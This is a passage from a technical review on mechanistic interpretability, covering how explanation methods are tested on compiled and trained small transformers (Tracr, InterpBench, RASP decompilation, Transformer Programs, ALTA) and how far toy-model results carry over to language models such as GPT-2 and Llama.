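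| Language model inside HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 identified most of the heads that carry the numbers to the end of the prompt, and generally recognised that some of the later parts look important but are not needed. Under the logit lens, a technique that reads a part's output as if it were the model's prediction, some parts of this circuit appear to contain the answer even though removing them makes little difference. Gemini often mistook correlation for cause and tended to describe such parts as producing the answer.

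Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the toy circuits but by far the worst on the Llama circuit. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal has a plausible cause. In the toy models, strict training leaves parts outside the circuit with almost no influence. HyVE examines only parts inside the circuit, so nearly every part it examines matters, and an agent that treats every suggestive signal as a cause will seldom lose marks. The Llama circuit also includes redundant parts, which Khan and colleagues kept to test whether HyVE could distinguish real causes from misleading signals.

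## Whether trained transformers count and sort the way compiled ones do

A compiled program is only one way for a transformer to solve a task, and training may find another. To check this, Weiss and colleagues, when they introduced RASP, trained transformers on the tasks they had programmed and compared the models' attention patterns with those the programs prescribe. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, note that the match varied between tasks and was only partial for reversal.

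Attention patterns are limited evidence because a head can attend to the right positions without contributing much to the answer. Later researchers have tested trained models on unfamiliar inputs or tried to extract the whole program from them.

### Copying and reversing strings

Zavoral and colleagues trained small transformers to copy, flip or reverse strings of a's and b's. Flipping a string means writing b for every a and a for every b. In the main experiment, every training string had 31 to 40 letters. The RASP programs for these tasks work at every length the compiled model accepts.

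The trained models were perfect or nearly perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but failed as soon as the strings got longer. Models for copying and flipping usually stopped too early, although their output up to that point was correct. Models trained on only one of these two tasks could also handle shorter strings. The reversal models failed on shorter strings too, and on longer ones even the start of their answers was wrong.

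In a second version of the tasks, the models had to pad each answer with extra letters to a total length of 70. A five-letter string needs 65 extra letters, but the training examples needed only 30 to 39. The models often stopped early on short strings, adding an amount of padding closer to that in training. They had apparently learned the typical amount of padding rather than the rule that the total must be 70.

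The reversal models had one layer, but Weiss and colleagues' program needs two, so the models probably used some other method within the familiar range. Zavoral and colleagues were still testing deeper models when they published.

### Extracting programs from ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrite ordinarily trained transformers as programs in their own variant of RASP, which is the reverse of what a compiler does. The first version of each program has a separate variable for every route that information can take through the network's heads, so it can be very long. A model with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and a model with four layers of four heads becomes 16,201,616 lines.

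Huang and colleagues then remove every part of the program that has little effect on the output and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "select the matching token". The two models in this example had both learned to name the most frequent letter in a string, and the method reduced them to the same three-line program. An extraction counts as successful if the program matches the model's output on at least 90% of inputs. The method also requires replacing layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation, and some models no longer work well after this change.

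In the three-line program, a head attends equally to all positions and averages the categorical vectors of the letters. For "abac", ignoring special tokens, the result is 1/2 for "a" and 1/4 each for "b" and "c". The letter with the largest share is the answer. Tracr programs avoid such mixtures of letters, but the trained models use them as histograms. Converting the shares to counts is unnecessary because the most frequent letter always has the largest share.

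One bracket model came closer to the compiled programs. Its task was to list the symbols that could come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. The program extracted from it averages over the start token and all brackets so far, which gives each symbol's share of the tokens. After "(()", opening brackets make up 2/4 of the tokens, and the closing bracket and start token make up 1/4 each. Opening brackets lead closing brackets by 1/4, which equals the start token's share, so one bracket is still open. An elementwise operation then allows another opening bracket if the lead is less than four times the start token's share, a closing bracket if the lead is positive, and the end of the string if the lead is zero.

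Tracr's `pair_balance` also compares the shares of opening and closing brackets, and selector width also uses the start token's share to recover a count, so training can arrive at something very similar to the compiled solution. But it doesn't always find the simplest version. In the models for maximum depths of 2 and 12, attention weighted opening and closing brackets differently, which made the programs more complicated.

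### A different way to sort

The sorting models found a different algorithm from the compiled one. They read a list of different numbers and a separator, then write the sorted list one number at a time. At each step, a head gives the most weight to numbers slightly larger than the last one written. An elementwise operation then picks the number with the most weight. For the input 10, 15, 4, 9, the steps are:

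| Last token | Larger numbers in the list | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| separator | (starts with the smallest) | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 10, 15 | 9 |
| 9 | 10, 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 15 | 15 |
| 15 | none | end marker |

If no larger number is left, the head spreads its attention, and the elementwise operation turns the result into the end marker. The compiled program counts smaller items and moves the whole list into place at once. It needs two heads, but the trained model in this example has only one. Huang and colleagues trained ten such models from different random starting points and got only two distinct programs.

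However, these models write their answers step by step and can attend only to earlier tokens, while the compiled program requires every position to attend to the whole list. So the result doesn't show which algorithm training would find in the compiled model's setting.

The extracted program for reversing lists without repeats also differs from the compiled one, which uses positions. It appears to take the number it has just written, find it in the original list, and copy the number before it. This method works only if each token occurs once, so it would fail on Zavoral and colleagues' strings of a's and b's. Huang and colleagues also trained models to copy strings made of two symbols, and even the best models failed on longer inputs.

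### Where extraction failed

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For eight of their eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one model still worked on the longer inputs, and the researchers could extract a program from it. For the other three, no model generalised to longer inputs, and extraction failed. These tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and parity, which asks whether the number of 1s is odd or even.

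They also tested 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. Models for 14 of them worked on longer inputs, but extraction succeeded for only nine. One of the five exceptions was the language of brackets nested at most 3 deep, even though extraction worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12. That model worked perfectly on longer inputs and failed only when the researchers replaced its layer normalisation. A failed extraction therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a simple algorithm.

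Huang and colleagues conclude that models that generalise to longer inputs often contain short programs, and that one shouldn't expect to find such programs in models that don't generalise. Their results mostly support this, with exceptions. They trained ten models per task from different starting points. On one copying task, all ten generalised, but only seven could be turned into programs. On another task, which asks for the most frequent bit in each of three interleaved strings, two models could be turned into programs although none of the ten generalised.

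Six other models were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on long ones. The researchers tried to extract programs that only had to match these models on the shorter inputs. This helped with three of them, but for the other three the match stayed near zero once layer normalisation had been replaced. Those last three may use complicated mechanisms, or they may just depend on layer normalisation.

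Parity may be difficult for a more basic reason. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* that C-RASP, a variant of RASP based on counting, cannot express parity. They learn C-RASP programs directly from example strings, without using a trained model, so the programs can show how to do a task but not how any particular transformer does it.

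### Transformer Programs and their hidden errors

In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues restricted transformers before training so that they could print the trained networks as Python code. In these networks, called Transformer Programs, the residual stream consists of separate named variables. One kind of attention head copies a value from a single position. Another adds up values from all matching positions, so it can count directly instead of recovering the count from an average. The MLP layers are lookup tables, and a final classifier gives each possible answer a score.

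Gradient descent cannot directly optimize discrete choices, such as which variable a head reads. The network therefore starts with weighted mixtures of the options, and training gradually pushes each mixture towards a single option. The selected options are then converted into lines of code.

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained 240 such models on each of nine tasks. The table gives the best models' results on six of those tasks.

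| Task | Correct tokens | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% |
| Most frequent tokens first | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

These scores come from random samples of inputs. To look for errors the samples had missed, Lee and colleagues used a solver, a program that searches for an input that breaks a given rule. It found that the histogram program, given seven copies of the number 4, answers 6 at every position instead of 7.

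The code shows why. The head counts seven 4s correctly, but the classifier can only output numbers from 1 to 6, because it takes its list of possible outputs from the training data, which contained no example with a count of 7. Such examples are rare. Inputs have up to seven items drawn from six symbols, and a random list of seven items repeats a single symbol throughout only once in 46,656 cases, while the researchers requested 20,000 training examples.

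Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model of the same size on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. The failures were all six inputs with a count of 7 and 36 of the 216 inputs whose highest count was 6. The model had 6 among its possible answers, so it must have had some difficulty with large counts besides a missing answer.

To fix the errors, Lee and colleagues added many examples with large counts to the training data. They designed about 45% of the examples to have one dominant symbol, and more than half of these contained only that symbol. They then retrained the whole model from five different starting points. All five new models were right on all 335,922 inputs.

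The repaired program still does more than the task requires. It uses the same counting operation as a handwritten histogram program, but the handwritten program needs only one layer and the retrained model has four. Given seven 4s, the model counts seven at each position and then adds these counts to get 49. The first count alone favours the answer 6, and the model outputs 7 only because of the sum.

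The sorting models were much harder to repair than the histogram models. The best program scored perfectly on the sampled test, yet it turned six 3s into 1, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3. Across all 19,530 possible inputs, models from five starting points made between 4 and 20 errors each. The training mixture that had repaired the histogram models raised the average from 11 errors to about 48. After about 30 exploratory retraining runs with several mixtures, Lee and colleagues had one model without errors, but another model trained on the same mixture made 68.

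### Readable code is not always an explanation

The program that puts the most frequent tokens first illustrates another problem. Given the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s. For the second position, the other parts of the program slightly favour 3 over 4. The count then lowers the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4, so the program outputs 4 again.

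Lee and colleagues retrained a larger version on more data with more ties, and it answered 4, 1, 1. Again, a head counted correctly but the classifier used the count badly. Each of the two programs has 96 learned heads and MLP layers and more than 2,000 lines of Python. The researchers could explain individual mistakes but did not recover the full ranking algorithm, even though they had all the code.

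Forcing a network into discrete choices can also change what it computes. Partway through training, one addition model got 90.5% of its answers completely right while it could still mix options, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.16% right. A readable program may therefore fail to describe the network it came from.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, restrict the network further. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable is a single number, each head is trained to fetch one value, and each small MLP usually receives just two inputs. They identify each head's pattern with statistical tests and then search for a formula that fits each MLP.

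The extracted code was perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, including adding the last two numbers and checking parity. Accuracy was 99% for adding binary numbers and 98% for balanced brackets, but only 67% for a division task and 2% for a physics task involving magnetism. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, and none of the tasks involved sorting a list.

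Their experiments also show that the algorithm a model learns depends on which components it has. One task asks for the larger of the current number x and the previous number p. With MLPs, the model computes p + ReLU(x − p), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For p = 3 and x = 5, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. When the researchers trained a model without MLPs, it learned to use an attention head that attends to both numbers and copies the larger one.

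### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The collection includes transformers, but the three networks that ARC analyses in detail are recurrent. They read a list one number at a time and update a small set of neurons at each step. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which is related to sorting.

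| List length | Neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | Explained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% | yes |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | only in part |

ARC wants an explanation to let a researcher estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on sample inputs. The practical goal is for this estimate to be at least as accurate as one from random testing with the same amount of computation. For a full understanding, ARC also limits how many surprising facts about the weights the explanation can assume. Measured in bits, these should not exceed the amount of optimisation that went into the network.

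The ten-parameter network meets this standard. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. It computes a weighted difference between them, with weights that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, the weights always give the right answer. In the other two, the weights are equal to within about one part in 2,000, so the network can make a mistake only when the two numbers are almost the same. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation assumes about 40 bits of facts, 22 of them for the near-equality of the weights in the last two regions.

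Checking every region becomes impractical in larger networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially. In the 432-parameter network, ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. One roughly stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number raises that maximum. After 3, 5, 9, the first holds 5 and the second holds 4. Three more neurons help to track the largest number with one item left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest item gives the second-largest.

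ARC then used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade version. Errors in the approximate descriptions also build up. Knowing a good algorithm for the task, and some of the neurons that seem to use it, was not enough to predict how often the trained network is right.

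One head of the compiled `frac_prevs` model has almost as many weights (392 in its two matrices), but the three-line program explains all of them. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still said that trained networks with dozens to hundreds of parameters may be very hard to interpret fully.

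## What a result on a small program says about a large model

Researchers test explanation methods on `frac_prevs` mainly because they want to use those methods on language models. A pass and a failure on a small program support different conclusions about a large model.

### Why passing proves little

Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique". Compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and they are more likely to fit the way researchers already think about transformers. Someone who thinks of a transformer as attention heads that move information and MLP layers that process it will write programs made of those steps. A method based on the same picture will do well on those programs, but a trained model may work in a way nobody has thought of.

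A small model also leaves few possibilities to rule out. Suppose a model has ten parts, two of which form the circuit, as in the `frac_prevs` model with four heads per layer. There are 45 ways to choose two parts out of ten. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the published circuit for the John-and-Mary task (IOI) uses 26 of them. The number of ways to choose 26 heads out of 144 is

144! / (26! × 118!) ≈ 3 × 10²⁸.

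A random guess has a 1 in 45 chance of being right on the toy model. On GPT-2 small, a computer checking a billion sets of heads per second would need more than 900 billion years to check them all.

Most discovery methods score each part or connection separately, so their work grows far more slowly than the number of possible circuits. But a larger model has more parts to misjudge. Suppose a method has a 5% chance of misjudging each part, independently of the others. It would get all ten parts of the small model right 60% of the time, and all 144 heads of GPT-2 small right 0.06% of the time. On average, it would wrongly include 0.4 parts in the small model and about six heads in GPT-2 small, nearly a quarter as many as the GPT-2 small circuit contains.

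Backup heads add to the work, because a researcher has to ablate several heads at once to find them. A small program with ten parts has only 45 pairs to test, while a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

Some methods become too slow to use on larger models. Edge activation patching swaps the value on one connection at a time and measures the effect directly, so the number of runs grows with the number of connections. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested it in the *MIB* benchmark. They could run it on GPT-2 small and the half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, but not on models with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

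### When a failure counts against a method

Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones. If they are right, a method that fails on compiled models will fail on trained ones too. They recommend TracrBench for testing methods but not for developing them, because the collection is small and its models' weights are very different from those of trained models.

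Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument for InterpBench, which they call a worst-case analysis. In their view, a method that can't recover accurate circuits from these models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The term "worst-case" is a little confusing, because these models are the easiest cases for the method.

Both arguments assume that small models are easier in every way that matters to the method. Lindner and colleagues concede that this may be false, since some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled models lack.

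Edge attribution patching (EAP) did worst on InterpBench's main models, but on GPT-2 small it was among the best methods that Mueller and colleagues tried. The InterpBench models have very small gradients, which may be a product of their training, so EAP's poor result there may be due more to how the models were trained than to the method. A researcher could check this by saving copies of a network at several points in its training and running EAP on each. If EAP got worse as the gradients shrank, while the circuit stayed the same, the training would be the cause.

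A method's failure on a small program is stronger evidence about large models when the cause of the failure also exists in large models. Lindner and colleagues suggest using compiled models to test probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a feature from a model's activity. Researchers often take a probe's success as a sign that the model represents the feature at that point. In the compiled `frac_prevs` model, a probe could detect the letter "a" in every layer, although the program only distinguishes x from other letters. A probe could also predict `is_x` perfectly before MLP 1 computes it, because the dimension for the letter x already holds the same information. So a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the feature, or that it has computed it yet. Large models can also carry unused information, so the same caution applies to them.

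### What a small model hides

Each InterpBench model does only one task, so a method can do well there even if it can't separate the different functions of a head in a language model. If ablating such a head lowers the score for "Mary", the head may have supplied the name, or it may have signalled that a name should come next. InterpBench also can't show whether a method works on models with backup parts, since the training for most of its models discourages them.

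Small models with one task also have too few features to show superposition. This makes them unsuitable for testing sparse autoencoders, the most popular tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. In a common version, it turns an activity vector h into feature strengths a, and then turns these back into an approximation ĥ:

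a = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂a + b₂.

The vector a has one entry per feature, and there are usually far more features than h has dimensions. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most feature strengths to zero, and λ sets how strongly it does so. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to something recognisable, even if the model stores its features in overlapping directions.

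Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their comparison because their models were too small, and had too few true features, for the results to mean much. The compiled `frac_prevs` model, for example, has 14 named variables in 14 dimensions, so there is no overlap to undo, and an autoencoder with thousands of features would have almost nothing to find. Gupta and colleagues see no objection in principle to testing autoencoders this way. A good method for finding features should recover the values of a program's variables, so a large enough model with a known program would be a fair test.

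Mueller and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on real language models, so they had to guess which variables the models use. For two-digit addition, they guessed that a model keeps track of whether to carry a one. Adding 17 and 25 requires a carry because the units add up to 12, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a method has found the features that hold the carry, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

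They measured how often such swaps gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers and sets of test pairs. In Llama-3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, sparse autoencoder features reached 38%, while the plain entries of the activity vector reached 47%. Directions trained specifically to hold the carry reached 54%. In Gemma-2, which has 2 billion parameters, every method scored near chance. Across all their tasks, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than plain entries.

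The carry results are hard to interpret because, as Mueller and colleagues point out, these models may not have a carry variable, or may store it in a form that none of the methods can find. A low score can therefore mean either that the method is poor or that the guess about the model was wrong. Researchers could tell which if they knew the model's program, but the existing models with known programs are too small for this kind of method.

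### Four kinds of smallness

The InterpBench model for `frac_prevs` differs from GPT-2 small in at least four ways. Its program is short, the model has few parts, it does only one task, and its training gave it unusual weights. If a method works on this model and fails on GPT-2 small, any of the four could be the reason. To find out which, a researcher would have to change one and keep the others fixed:

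| Difference | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Program size | networks of the same size, trained in the same way to run programs of 5, 10, 20 and 40 operations |
| Model size | the same program in networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 parts |
| Number of tasks | a network that runs one program, and a network of the same size that runs this program and several others |
| Unnatural weights | a compiled or strictly trained network, and a network of the same size that learned the task from examples |

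Tracr is no use for the first comparison because it sets the network's size to fit the program. Strict training is better suited because the researcher chooses the new network's size.

Gupta and colleagues made a version of the last comparison when they tested how natural their networks are. A network that learns from examples may use a different algorithm, so its true circuit is unknown. They could therefore compare how accuracy changed when they removed the parts ACDC had rejected, but not how much of the true circuit ACDC had found.

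Some evidence on model size comes from ordinary language models. Earlier researchers had concluded that Pythia models of all sizes solve the John-and-Mary task one way, and that GPT-2 small and medium solve it another way. Sun and Toneva checked this with their method for recognising the same program in two models, using ten variants of each model and 200 sentences. The similarity score averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

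Pythia-2.8B therefore seems to do the task the same way as Pythia-160M, although it has about 17 times as many parameters. Sun and Toneva also cite a finding that the circuits in larger Pythia models need more parts, even though the procedure is the same. So a larger model can have a larger circuit without running a longer program. GPT-2 small's published circuit has 26 heads, but its procedure may have far fewer steps.

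The match between families and procedures isn't perfect. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to the GPT-2 models than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

### Do the rankings carry over?

Toy models might still rank explanation methods in the same order as language models do, even if the absolute scores mean little. Mueller and colleagues provide data for a rough check. They trained a small InterpBench-style model with a known circuit for the John-and-Mary task, then ran many of the same methods on it and on four language models.

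On the small model, they measured how well each method ranked the true connections (AUROC). The language models have no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measured how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's behaviour. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the wrong one, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that reproduces the full model's gap has a faithfulness of 1. The circuit-model distance is the average of |1 − f(C)| over circuits of increasing size, so 0 is the best result. With the benchmark's fixed sizes, a method whose circuits do nothing until they include every connection would score about 0.75, close to what random rankings get.

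The table gives the results for the John-and-Mary task. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, and lower is better in the rest.

| Method | Small model (AUROC) | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP with integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| EAP, replacing values with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
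| EAP, replacing values with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
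| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

One version of integrated gradients varies the activity inside the model step by step, while the other varies only the model's input. The information flow routes method involves no interventions. It keeps a connection if what one part writes is similar to what the next part reads.

Seven of these methods, not counting the random ranking, ran on all five models. Spearman's rank correlation, calculated from their scores, is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two models and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The small model's correlation is 0.47 with GPT-2 small, 0.62 with Llama-3.1, and 0.67 with both Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2. The correlation between any two of these four language models is at least 0.93.

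The small model's ranking carries over only partly. Even that is uncertain, because two unrelated rankings of seven methods would show a correlation as strong as 0.67 about one time in ten. Part of the gap could also come from using a different measure for the small model. The test on the language models swaps in values from other inputs, which gives methods that do the same an advantage they don't get from AUROC, the small model's measure. For example, EAP with averages beats EAP with values from another input on the small model, but on GPT-2 small its distance is almost ten times as large as the other version's.

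A method can pass on a small model and still fail on a large one. On the small model, information flow routes did as well as one version of EAP with integrated gradients. That version did very well on all four language models, but information flow routes did worse than a random ranking on Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1.

Edge activation patching seems to contradict the claim that failure on a toy model predicts failure on a language model. It did worse than random on the toy model but had the best score of any method tested on GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, which could explain its uneven results. A good behaviour score also doesn't prove that a method has found GPT-2's true circuit. Still, failure on one toy model isn't a good enough reason to discard a method.

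The advantage of integrated gradients over plain EAP, which InterpBench showed clearly, has carried over better to larger models. Across Mueller and colleagues' 11 combinations of model and task, the activations version of integrated gradients did better than plain EAP in five, equally well in three and worse in three. All three worse results came from Llama-3.1, the largest model, on multiple-choice questions, the tasks that least resemble RASP programs.

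Llama-3.1 has about 70 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, yet the order of the seven methods barely changes between them. Of the four kinds of smallness, model size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the toy model's different ranking, although the step from a toy model to GPT-2 small could matter more than the step from there to Llama. The other possible causes are the short program, the single task, the unnatural weights and the different measure, and these results can't separate their effects.

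*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, found that two strategies worked particularly well for locating circuits: combining several methods, and filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. The competition scored circuits by how well they preserved a model's behaviour, so its results don't show whether these strategies recover more of the true circuit. Testing them on models with known circuits would help to settle that, even if the models are small.

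## Writing and compiling longer programs

Researchers need longer programs with known circuits to find out how program size affects an explanation method, and the existing collections contain very few. Tracr can compile longer programs, but the network can quickly become too large to run. Strict training has the same problem because it uses the compiled model as a teacher, and it also often fails on new programs.

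### How the network grows with the program

Because Tracr reserves separate dimensions for every variable through all layers, the width of the residual stream is a sum over the program's variables v:

D = Σᵥ dᵥ

The term dᵥ is 1 for a numerical variable and the number of possible values for a categorical one. For the `frac_prevs` model described earlier, the sum is 14. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A program with that vocabulary would need about 50,000 dimensions for the input tokens and another 50,000 for each further variable that holds a token.

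A compiler could save space by reusing dimensions. For a chain of 40 steps, each producing a categorical variable with 100 values that only the next step reads, Tracr would reserve 4,000 dimensions. With reuse, 200 would be enough, because only one step's input and output have to exist at the same time. Layers can only add to the residual stream, so a layer would have to subtract each old value before another variable could use its dimensions. The compiler could still record which variable each dimension holds at each layer, so the answer key would remain exact, unlike when Lindner and colleagues compressed their models by training.

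MLP layers can grow even faster. If an operation combines two categorical variables, Lindner and colleagues give the layer one hidden unit for every pair of values. The unit for "New" followed by "York" can compute ReLU(n + y − 1), where n is 1 if the first token is "New" and y is 1 if the second is "York". The result is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The layer needs 25 such units for five possible tokens and 2.5 billion for a vocabulary of 50,000. The matrix connecting those 2.5 billion units to the two variables' 100,000 dimensions would have 250 trillion entries, nearly all zero.

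Tracr builds a separate unit for every pair of tokens, even though many functions don't need that many. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for example, checking whether two tokens are equal takes only 50,000 units, one for each token that could occur twice.

### Why one head cannot compute every "or"

A RASP program can join selectors with "and", "or" and "not". Tracr allows this only when both selectors compare the same variables, because the combination is then a single comparison. For example, joining "smaller than" and "equal to" with "or" gives "smaller than or equal to".

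"Or" becomes difficult when the selectors compare different variables. Suppose the position of the word "cat" should select every word with the same first letter or the same last letter. A head can add one point for each match:

| | cot | cup | hat | hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first letter | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same last letter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Selector for "or" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

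Tracr multiplies scores by 100, so "cot" gets 200 and "cup" and "hat" get 100 each. Softmax then gives "cot" almost all the attention. This is correct for "and", where a start token with a score of 150 can take the attention if no word matches twice. It is wrong for "or", because "cup" and "hat" should receive as much attention as "cot".

Different weights would not solve the problem. When "cat" is the query, the head's score for a word is one number for its first letter plus another for its last letter. "Cot" and "hat" have to score the same, and both end in "t", so the numbers for "c" and "h" must be equal. But then "cup" and "hop", which both end in "p", also score the same, although the head should select only "cup". Lindner and colleagues prove more generally that if two selectors use different variables, a single head can compute their "or" in very restricted cases at most.

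An earlier MLP layer can solve this by combining the two variables into one, with a separate value for every pair. A single selector can then look up which pairs match. In the example, the 26 possible first letters and 26 possible last letters would take up 26 × 26 = 676 dimensions instead of 52. If the selector also depended on the word's length, from 1 to 10 letters, it would need 6,760. A selector that combines the token and the index, as in Weiss and colleagues' program for sorting with duplicates, would need 50 million dimensions for 50,000 tokens and 1,000 positions.

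If the program only has to count the selected positions, it does not need a variable for pairs. In the example, two words match in the first letter, two in the last and one in both, so 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 words match in at least one. The program can use a separate head for each of the three counts. Yang and Chiang use the same identity in a proof about C-RASP, their counting version of RASP.

### Loops and sparse rules in ALTA

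*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language and compiler from Google. Its programs can repeat a step until the input is finished, which RASP programs cannot do. An ALTA program consists of a set of variables, a set of attention heads and one function for the MLP. The compiler turns these into the weights of a single layer, which the network applies repeatedly, either for a fixed number of passes or until a chosen variable shows that the work is done. A transformer with this kind of stopping rule is called a Universal Transformer.

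Their main example computes parity, which is 1 if a list contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Each position stores a parity bit, which starts as the input digit, and a mark that says whether the bit is final. Only the first position is final at the start. In each pass, two heads fetch the bit and the mark from the position to the left. If that neighbour is final and the current position is not, the MLP combines the two bits (1 if they differ, 0 if they are equal) and marks the current position as final. On the input 1, 0, 1, this gives:

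| | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (final) | 0 | 1 |
| After pass 1 | 1 (final) | 1 (final) | 1 |
| After pass 2 | 1 (final) | 1 (final) | 0 (final) |

The last position ends at 0 because the list contains two 1s. A list of N digits takes N − 1 passes, but the number of weights stays the same. A version that uses relative positions works for lists of any length. This is consistent with the finding that C-RASP cannot express parity, because a C-RASP program compiles into a fixed number of layers, while the number of passes in ALTA grows with the input.

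Each pass overwrites the same variables, so a longer computation doesn't need a wider residual stream. ALTA also avoids Tracr's full lookup tables. Its MLP has one hidden unit for each rule, such as "if the left neighbour is final with bit 1, and this position is not final and has bit 0, set the bit to 1". A rule can ignore variables that don't matter to it. Shaw and colleagues give the example of checking whether a string belongs to a vocabulary. For five-letter strings, a full table has 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) entries, while a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs only 10,000 rules.

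They also wrote a program that adds two whole numbers of any length. If the longer number has N digits, the compiled network needs N + 2 layers. It was right on every sampled problem with 1 to 50 digits.

Their longest example solves SCAN, a test in which a model translates commands into actions, such as "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. The program parses the command into a tree and then reads off the actions. It gets every example in the dataset right. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, yet the MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units. The longest commands take up to 512 layers, all with the same weights.

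An ALTA model can carry out a long computation with few distinct parts. This would make it a good test of whether an explanation method can follow many steps, but a weaker test of whether the method can find a large circuit. Shaw and colleagues mention testing interpretability tools only as a possible future use of ALTA.

Ordinary training also seems to find different solutions. For parity, Shaw and colleagues compared the step-by-step program with one that counts the 1s in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd. The counting program has more rules (31 against 7, excluding rules the training data did not require). Transformers trained on lists of up to 20 digits still behaved like the counting program. They could handle some longer lists, but not lists with more 1s than they had seen in training. On SCAN, none of the trained transformers generalised well, even with 256 encoder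 and 256 decoder layers.

Shaw and colleagues also trained the MLP on a program's intermediate values, which resembles strict training. The step-by-step program with relative positions worked on longer lists, but a version with absolute positions did not. They could predict such failures without training, by deleting every rule and condition that the training inputs did not require and running the remaining program. Anyone training a network to follow a longer program could use the same check to see whether the planned inputs exercise all of it.

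### C-RASP and ordinary transformers

C-RASP programs compile exactly into transformers with layer normalisation and ordinary causal softmax attention, for inputs of any length. Tracr and ALTA produce networks without layer normalisation. In a C-RASP model, every head attends equally to all positions so far. Softmax gives exactly equal weights when all the scores are the same, so the heads don't need Tracr's very large scores.

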